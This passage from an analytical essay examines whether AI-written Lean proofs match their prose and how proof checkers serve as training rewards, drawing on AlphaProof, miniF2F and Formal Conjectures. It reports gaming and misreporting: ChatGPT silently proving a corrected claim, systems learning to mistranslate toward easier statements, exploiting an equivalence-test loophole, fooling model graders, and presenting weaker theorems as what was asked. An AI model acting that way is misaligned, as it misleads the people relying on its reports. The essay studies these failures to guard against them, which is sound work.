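ChatGPT was given a wrong proof and asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. But at x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative for x ≥ −1 because the first factor is a square and the second is at least 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorization and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was correct.

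In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) suggests formalizing a proof you are unsure of to see whether the argument breaks. That works if the formalizer stops at the break and reports it, as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández did with Roby's lemma. But an AI system that only has to produce code that compiles can keep revising the code until it compiles. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the system uses the written proof as a guide and Lean checks only whether the result proves the theorem. If the written proof is wrong, the system can finish only by departing from it.

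Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is a bound in Lemma 8.6. Let F be a smooth function of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each direction and averages to zero. The lemma concerns the solution φ of

(√2 − 1)·∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the bound are

paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C·‖F‖ₘ₊₄

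Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K·‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where the constants C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of F. If F is a single wave that oscillates 100 times per unit, each derivative multiplies its size by about 600, so apart from the constants Lean's bound is about 600 times worse.

To see where the extra derivative comes from, we can split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be small, so the division may enlarge the wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at k has size at most about (1 + |k|)^(−m−4). Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies this by at most about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. Altogether the wave contributes at most about

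(1 + |k|)^(1 + m − m − 4) = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

There are roughly r waves at distance r from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result with exponent −4 instead of −3, so it needs the extra derivative.

This calculation suggests that the paper's bound is correct, but Lean did not check it. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound.

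The other example comes from a step showing that two solutions of the same problem are equal. The paper has to limit the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. Its bound depends on B, a measure of how much the two velocities differ, while Lean's bound also involves A, which measures how fast that difference changes from place to place. The leading terms are

paper: (B + 1)·√B / R

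Lean: (√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²)

The arguments also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses only an easier special case, which is why A appears. If the paper had misapplied the theorem, the Lean check could not have caught the error, because the formal proof never uses the theorem in its published form. Both bounds can still plausibly serve the same purpose. The paper shows that A limits B, and if B is at most about A, then for large A both leading terms are at most about A^(3/2)/R.

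Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error. They object to treating the code as verification of the prose, which they say needs the same peer review as any other proof.

### Harder than the halting problem

They also argue that no AI system could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Their example is a textbook whose author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one called p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

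p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is school algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists.

Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n there is a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. A careless translation still passes Lean's check, because mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity, even though the original definition gives N no value.

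A faithful translator would therefore have to work out whether N exists. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that deciding whether N exists is harder still, provided the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n. By a known result, we can convert any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, we could only test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would never end if the program halted on all of them. Their theorem rules out any cleverer method. More complicated definitions of N give harder and harder problems, without limit.

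The theorem rules out an infallible translator, but it doesn't show how often translation fails. It covers all polynomials, so a translator could handle every definition in every mathematics journal and still fail on some polynomial that nobody will ever write down. Authors usually define a number only when its existence is obvious or they have proved it, so the translator only has to formalize their reason. A similar theorem rules out a program that decides whether any statement about whole numbers is true, yet people and AI systems keep proving such statements.

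The theorem also assumes a translator that must always either translate faithfully or declare the text untranslatable. A translator without that requirement could write "if N exists, then …" and leave the reader to determine whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy system would have to admit ignorance in many cases. Human translators have no known way to avoid the theorem's limit either.

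The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, where every quantity in both bounds is well defined. The loop explains them better, since nobody required the system to prove Lemma 8.6 as written. That seems fixable, because if the challenge file had included the paper's version of the bound, a proof of the weaker one would have failed the comparison.

### How often do the texts diverge?

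There is little evidence on whether formal proofs written by AI cover what the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues give two examples, both bounds that they already suspected. They told ChatGPT about their concern, asked it to find discrepancies, and checked by hand what it found. They don't say how many of the paper's lemmas match their formal versions.

They also describe a project in which Meta translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta, its system formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry part, the system had proved what was already in mathlib and failed on everything else. These are informal comments on two parts of the collection, but they describe a much worse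 failure than a changed exponent, because statements were wrong or missing. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined Claude's Fermat proof more methodically. One AI agent compared each selected passage from the mathematical literature with the Lean code and reported what matched and what differed. A second agent then checked the report against the passage and the code, challenged apparent mismatches, and searched for Lean theorems the first had missed. This led to several corrections.

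Claude's proof broadly follows the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, but many of its intermediate results differ. Some cover only Frey curves, the elliptic curves that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce. Others use a different definition of modularity. In the exposition, an elliptic curve is modular if it meets any of several equivalent conditions, such as having a suitable map onto it from a *modular curve*. Claude's definition requires a modular form whose coefficients, at all but finitely many primes, match numbers found by counting the elliptic curve's points modulo those primes. For example, y² = x³ − x has seven solutions modulo 5, so its number for the prime 5 is 5 − 7 = −2, and the fifth coefficient of the matching modular form is also −2.

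Matching coefficients are enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who needed the map would have to prove a theorem connecting the two definitions, and Asher found none in the code. Claude also replaced the exposition's condition that two representations are the same with the condition that certain coefficients agree modulo a prime. Asher found no formal link between those conditions either.

None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error, either in the literature or in Lean. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because AI agents did both passes and covered only selected passages. His results do fit Anthropic's warning against citing Claude's versions of famous theorems.

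### Which parts have to match?

If we just want to know whether a theorem is true, only the final statement and its definitions must be faithful, so mismatches in the intermediate steps don't matter. The Lean proof about Navier–Stokes, for example, doesn't depend on the wording of Lemma 8.6 in the paper. Flyspeck's hand translation was more dangerous because the final theorem depended on it.

But mathematicians also use papers as a source of lemmas and methods. Someone who cites the bound with m + 4 derivatives relies on a claim that Lean did not check, even though the paper came with a Lean proof of its main theorem. Voevodsky's false lemma went unnoticed for years partly because other people trusted it, and a reader who believes that a computer has checked a lemma has even less reason to look for an error. Bastounis and colleagues add that wrong prose could mislead people about why a theorem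 is true and end up in the training data of later AI systems.

Readers can cite the Lean lemma and ignore the prose. This gives them a verified statement, but it may have a weaker bound or an unusual definition, and they have to find the right declaration among thousands. Ordinary papers also contain slips in the proofs of true theorems, but a referee has normally read at least the hard parts. If journals accept Lean code in place of that reading, the main theorem will be more reliable than before, but the prose around it will be less so.

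Authors could avoid much of the confusion by saying next to each numbered result whether Lean has checked it as written, in a different form, or not at all. The comparator could test claims that a result was checked as written if the challenge file contained the lemmas as well as the main theorem. Somebody would still have to confirm that each formal lemma matches the prose, which would take a lot of reading for a long paper. It may be enough to confirm this for the lemmas that other people are likely to use.

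Mathematicians' published advice so far holds people responsible for the prose. In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. The resulting report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice. Where co-authors have not clearly divided their roles, it asks them to collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, a responsibility that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) calls this norm long established but notes that people can now prompt an AI system for arguments they can neither understand nor verify. Alpöge released only Lean code, and so at least did not ask readers to trust prose that nobody had checked.

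The Harvard group also wants subject experts to guide the building of shared formal libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every later theorem that depends on it.

Someone also has to turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. Harvard CMSA considers this work an important contribution and wants hiring and promotion committees to recognize it. Rubinstein's draft on the Riemann hypothesis is an early example. It numbers the hypotheses it does not prove, identifies the inputs taken from the Lean code, and lists what remains to be written.

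## Proof checkers as a source of reward for AI systems

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled it, and experts had already vetted the statement. An AI system in training may attempt tens of millions of statements that nobody has read. The system learns from whichever proofs the checker accepts, so errors in the statements can affect what it learns.

### How AlphaProof learned

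Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how they trained AlphaProof. They first trained a neural network with 3 billion parameters to predict text from a large collection of code and mathematics. Then they trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib, each consisting of what remained to be proved and the tactic a person used next, so at this point the network could only imitate people.

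The proof reward enters in the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and error. AlphaProof repeats four steps:

1. A scheduling program picks a formal statement. People had formalized far too few problems for this, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
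2. The scheduler tells AlphaProof either to prove the statement or to disprove it, with equal probability. The network suggests tactics, Lean tries them out, and the search continues from the most promising positions.
3. Lean checks the result. A proof counts only if it is complete and uses no axioms beyond the standard three.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, so that it becomes more likely to choose those tactics in similar positions. AlphaProof discards failed attempts.

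AlphaProof's reward also favors short proofs by subtracting one point for each tactic. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts, so branches of three and seven tactics reduce the reward by 7 points rather than 10. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The scheduler also gives the highest priority to statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others, because practice on these is most useful. Statements it has repeatedly failed to prove or disprove get a tenth of that priority, and those it has proved twelve times in a row get a thousandth. AlphaProof never returns to a statement it has disproved.

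This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. The trained system solved 33% of a set of past Olympiad problems with two TPU-minutes for each. For harder problems, AlphaProof can run the whole loop again on a single target. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on them. With 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 58% of the same set.

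Newer systems combine this kind of prover with a general language model. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro sketches a proof, revises it in response to Lean's error messages, and hands smaller goals to AlphaProof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a benchmark developed mainly at Google DeepMind, reports that a development version of Nexus proved 66 of 100 statements that were not open problems. Gemini alone proved about 22 in a single reply, and AlphaProof alone proved about 49. Only half of the 100 are research results, and the rest are textbook facts and simple tests. The checker provides reward when AlphaProof trains and corrections when Nexus works on a proof.

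ByteDance instead trained the language model itself to use such tools in Seed-Prover 1.5. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

### Why a few bad statements matter

Suppose that 5% of the statements in a training set are misstated, and that most of the mistakes make the problem easier. The system can prove 90% of the misstated problems but only 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 statements, 500 are misstated and the system proves 450 of them. It also proves 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. The share of rewarded proofs that are for misstated problems is

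0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32%.

So a 5% error rate among the statements becomes a 32% error rate among the successes. More generally, if a fraction m of the statements are misstated, and the system proves a fraction q of those and a fraction s of the sound ones, the share is

mq / (mq + (1 − m)s).

The result depends heavily on how hard the sound problems are:

| Sound problems the system can prove | Share of rewarded proofs that are for misstated problems |
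|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |

As a system improves on a fixed set of problems, the distortion shrinks, but developers usually move on to harder problems, which increases it again. On open conjectures, where real successes are rare, a proof is therefore more likely to indicate a flawed statement. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers on its whole collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find misstatements.

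The example assumes that q is 90%, but many misstatements make a problem harder or impossible. Nexus proved 66 of a set of 100 statements, and an audit found that at least 14 of the 100 did not match their sources. Four of the 14 were unprovable, seven were about as hard as the intended problem or harder, and only three were weaker. With s still at 10%, q would be about 26% if a system always proved the three weaker statements and proved the seven as often as sound problems. If 5% of statements were misstated, about 12% of the system's proofs would then be of misstated problems, instead of 32%. However, experts had reviewed these statements, and machine translations may contain different mistakes.

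### How problems get misstated

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) revised miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 school and Olympiad problems. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original Lean statements were unprovable. Others oversimplified the problem by leaving out part of the question or adding a helpful assumption, and some asked for a proof only for nonnegative numbers when the informal statement covered all real numbers.

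They classed 81 problems as excessively simplified and tested five AI provers on these before and after correcting them:

| Prover | Solved as originally stated (of 81) | Solved after correction (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 47 | 17 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 59 | 22 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 61 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66 | 44 |
| Goedel-V2 | 73 | 55 |

The best prover solved 90% of the oversimplified problems, the same rate as in the example above. Correcting the statements lowered the scores of the two weakest provers the most. Goedel-V2 solved about one and a half times as many problems as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on the original statements, and more than three times as many on the corrected ones. So misstated problems can also make the gap between two systems look smaller than it is. Part of the drop in scores may have occurred because the original statements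 had been public for years and could have been in the training data.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested a complete pipeline, in which one model translated each problem into Lean and another tried to prove the translation. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the problems in the test half of the benchmark, but only 49.2% of the problems had a proof of what the original competition asked. More than a third of the accepted proofs therefore deserved no credit. After the benchmark's statements were corrected to match each other, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, and that share fell to about 6%, which shows that much of the problem was in the benchmark rather than in the models.

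The *Formal Conjectures* team has fixed 291 misstatements in its collection, which now holds 7,559 statements. It attributes 87% of them to the formalizer. In one case, someone meant to say that all the coefficients of a polynomial are odd, but wrote that the coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every natural number i. Every polynomial has coefficient 0 for all powers of x above its highest term, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition, just as no number was prime in the early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity.

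Even the type of number can change the answer to a question. If a problem asks for the value of ½ × 2 without specifying the type, Lean allows two answers, 1 for fractions and 0 for natural numbers, where it rounds ½ down to 0. The benchmark now requires question writers to fix the type of the answer in advance.

### Solving the easier Erdős problem

Sometimes the formalizer copies the source correctly, but the source is flawed. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. The formal statement contained an assumption that did not belong, but the proof never used it.

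Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, raised a different concern in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened. Erdős had asked a harder version of the question in a joint 1996 paper and an easier one in two 1997 problem collections. Aristotle solved the easier version, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant to ask the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it. He also thought that the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem, and that perhaps nobody had seriously tried it.

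Lean correctly accepted this proof, and the comparator would have too. A person had to know the history of the problem to see that the harder question was still open. A system rewarded for proofs would get the same reward for either version, so if it could choose, it would do best to attempt the easier one.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem that people recognized as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution found in the literature. *Formal Conjectures* gives the same problem as its example of a source that contains a mathematical error or clearly fails to say what was intended. In such a case, too, someone has to decide what Erdős meant before a proof can count as an answer.

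Formalization can also improve the statement of a problem. Problem 978 asks how often certain polynomials take values that are not divisible by high powers. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the wording needed extra conditions, which the website now states.

AI systems also solve problems without finding an easier reading of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 problems chosen for being interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026. People and AI systems have since solved 17. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem, two famous questions in algebra and geometry, before AI-assisted work settled them in 2026. Formal proofs then confirmed both results against those existing statements, so nobody could have adjusted the statements to suit the proofs.

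### Can a system learn from wrong problems?

Machine translations of problems into Lean are less reliable than a reviewed benchmark. Hubert and colleagues asked Lean experts to judge their model's translations of 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems, one translation per problem. The experts accepted 60% of the Olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam translations, but only a third of those in Olympiad combinatorics. The million problems used in training may have been easier to translate on average, but millions of the 80 million resulting statements were probably mistranslated.

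Hubert and colleagues used inaccurate translations anyway, arguing that every formal statement is a valid exercise, whether or not it matches the original problem. For example, the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n is true for all ordinary whole numbers. A careless translation uses Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so for n = 0 the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. The translated claim is false, and AlphaProof would get a reward for disproving it, learning something correct about Lean but nothing about the original claim.

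The results support this argument. AlphaProof's success rate rose steadily on hand-formalized benchmarks held out of its training. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts formalized the five non-geometry problems, and AlphaProof solved three. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all three solutions full marks. So a system can learn to prove theorems well from a collection of statements with many mistakes, if people formalize the final problem correctly. Even experts do not always find this easy, since they failed to formalize one of the combinatorics problems on the first day.

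AlphaProof's scheduler also soon gives a very low priority to misstated problems that are trivial to prove, so they cannot keep supplying rewards. The 32% in the example is for a single pass through the statements, and with this scheduler the share should fall in later passes.

The danger is greater if one model writes both the statement and the proof and is rewarded when Lean accepts the pair. If it can prove 10% of its faithful translations and 90% of its inaccurate but easier ones, the inaccurate ones earn nine times as much reward on average, so training would teach it to mistranslate. AlphaProof avoided this by using a separate translation model. Experts had formalized some problems by hand, and the translation model learned from its own attempts only when AlphaProof could prove them equivalent to the experts' versions.

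This test also has a loophole, because Lean treats two statements as equivalent if each implies the other, which holds for any two true statements. A prover can show that "There are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4" by proving each separately. Hubert and colleagues ran the comparison with a version of AlphaProof that had little computing power, which should make such proofs rare for hard problems that a weak prover could not prove outright. For easy problems, passing the test is weak evidence that the translation was faithful.

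### Which human precedents carry over

Flyspeck offered people cash bounties for proving lemmas, which is close to how a proof reward works for an AI system. But the contributors presumably cared whether the Kepler conjecture was true, and most would have told Hales if a typing error had made a lemma trivial. A system that learns only from the reward is not rewarded for reporting such an error, and training makes it better at finding similar ones.

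Adams wanted auditors of formal proofs to assume malice. This is the right assumption for a trained system, although it looked excessive for a project run by colleagues who trusted each other. The system need not intend anything. If it tries a shortcut by chance, the reward makes it more likely to try it again. Training can also reinforce the use of flaws in the checker itself, so developers should recheck accepted proofs with independent software.

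Human projects relied on people reading the final statement closely. The Kepler conjecture fits in a few lines, which experts can study for as long as they like. Reading 80 million training statements at one minute each would take about 670 work-years, compared with Hales's estimate of 20 for all of Flyspeck. People can read a sample instead. In the example with 5% misstatements, 200 random statements would include about 10 misstatements, while 200 random accepted proofs would include about 64 proofs of misstatements. Sampling accepted proofs therefore shows much better what the system is learning from, and it can help people find the mistakes worth fixing.

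The Liquid Tensor team's practice of testing definitions by examples carries over better, because provers can do much of the testing. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts about definitions, and nearly all of them have proofs. A test that some polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately. But tests of definitions will not catch a missing condition in a statement whose definitions are correct. A missing condition often makes the statement false, and then trying to disprove it is a better check.

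The difficulty of the Liquid Tensor proof was some evidence that the definitions did not make the theorem trivial. Developers can likewise treat a surprisingly short proof as a warning, but only when they have good reason to think the problem is hard. Many short proofs will be genuine in a set of millions of exercises of unknown difficulty.

The record of published mathematics is less helpful for judging machine-translated problems. When formalizers found mistakes in accepted proofs, the main theorem was usually still true, often because the author had other reasons for believing it. When a translation model drops a condition from a problem, nobody has independent reasons to believe the resulting statement. It may be false or not worth proving even if the original problem is sound.

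### Model graders

Developers can instead reward the informal proof, using a *model grader*, a language model that reads the proof and scores it. This requires no translation and works in fields where Lean lacks the definitions. The grader can also judge the text that people will read, which a proof checker cannot do. The Navier–Stokes study by Bastounis and colleagues shows that Lean can establish a theorem without checking the written proof.

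But a wrong proof can persuade a grader. Several AI reviews of a paper on subcategories missed two gaps that GPT-5.6 Sol later found by formalizing the paper. If a persuasive mistake earns the same reward as a correct step, training will produce more such mistakes. Hubert and colleagues write that current methods for checking informal reasoning depend on systems "that cannot be fully trusted".

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* gives some idea of how large the errors can be by comparing an automated judge with Lean experts, although it concerns translations of problems rather than proofs. The judge used one language model to translate each Lean statement back into ordinary language and another to compare the result with the original. With up to 128 attempts at each problem, a translation model called Herald had a success rate of about 97% according to the judge, but about 66% according to the experts.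 For Kimina, a better translation model, the rates were 98% and about 89%.

With only one attempt per test problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. It accepted 50% of Herald's translations, while the experts accepted 55%. For Kimina, the figures were 59% and 88%. So the judge rejected some correct translations as well as approving some wrong ones, and more attempts per problem gave it more chances to approve a wrong one.

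Suppose that a judge wrongly approves a bad translation only 3% of the time. If a model makes 128 bad attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 98%.

The errors would not be independent in practice, because a judge that interprets a problem correctly may reject every bad translation of it. The comparison also overstates the judge's errors, since the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, not at all 128. But in reinforcement learning, the system makes far more attempts than this and learns from the ones that succeed. A grader whose grades closely match experts' grades on ordinary proofs may therefore do much worse on proofs from a system trained to earn high grades from it.

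Developers could require both checks, with Lean verifying the formal proof and a grader confirming that the prose matches it. A grader's mistake could then let through a bad explanation but not a false formal theorem. Somebody would still have to check that the formal statement was the intended one.

### What the reward leaves out

Because nothing rewards AlphaProof for clarity, it can write proofs that Lean accepts but that would teach a student very little. In a solution to a Putnam problem about an integral, published in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, it considers separately the case in which there are no real numbers and dismisses it in one step. In other proofs it names variables "and" or "from'", and packs many operations into a single line. The penalty for each tactic may encourage this packing, since a long tactic is penalized no more than a short one.

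The reward also does not measure importance. AlphaProof's scheduler classes a problem as "interesting" if it is new to the system or the system solves it only some of the time, which is a sensible way to choose exercises. Mathematicians usually call a problem interesting for other reasons, such as that its solution would explain other results or provide a method that works elsewhere. Bloom's comments on Problem 124 make this kind of judgment, using knowledge of the field that the formal statement does not contain.

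A reward that depends only on the formal proof gives a general language model no incentive to explain its work honestly. The model is not penalized for describing an easier theorem as the one the user asked about or for failing to mention a suspicious assumption, and it is not rewarded for admitting failure. AlphaProof writes only Lean, so it has little opportunity to mislead anyone in words. Developers could reward models for reporting misstated problems, and *Formal Conjectures* calls the ability to detect such problems valuable. They would need to confirm the reports, since a model could otherwise earn rewards by reporting every problem it could not solve as misstated.

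Outside mathematics, there is usually no formal proof to check. Lean can confirm that a conclusion about a patient follows from stated assumptions, but not that the patient has the symptoms described. Lean also cannot confirm an AI agent's account of what it did on a computer unless people first find a way to record those actions reliably and state formally what the agent was supposed to do. AlphaProof's benchmarks contain only mathematics, so its scores are not evidence that training on proofs makes a system more truthful about anything else.
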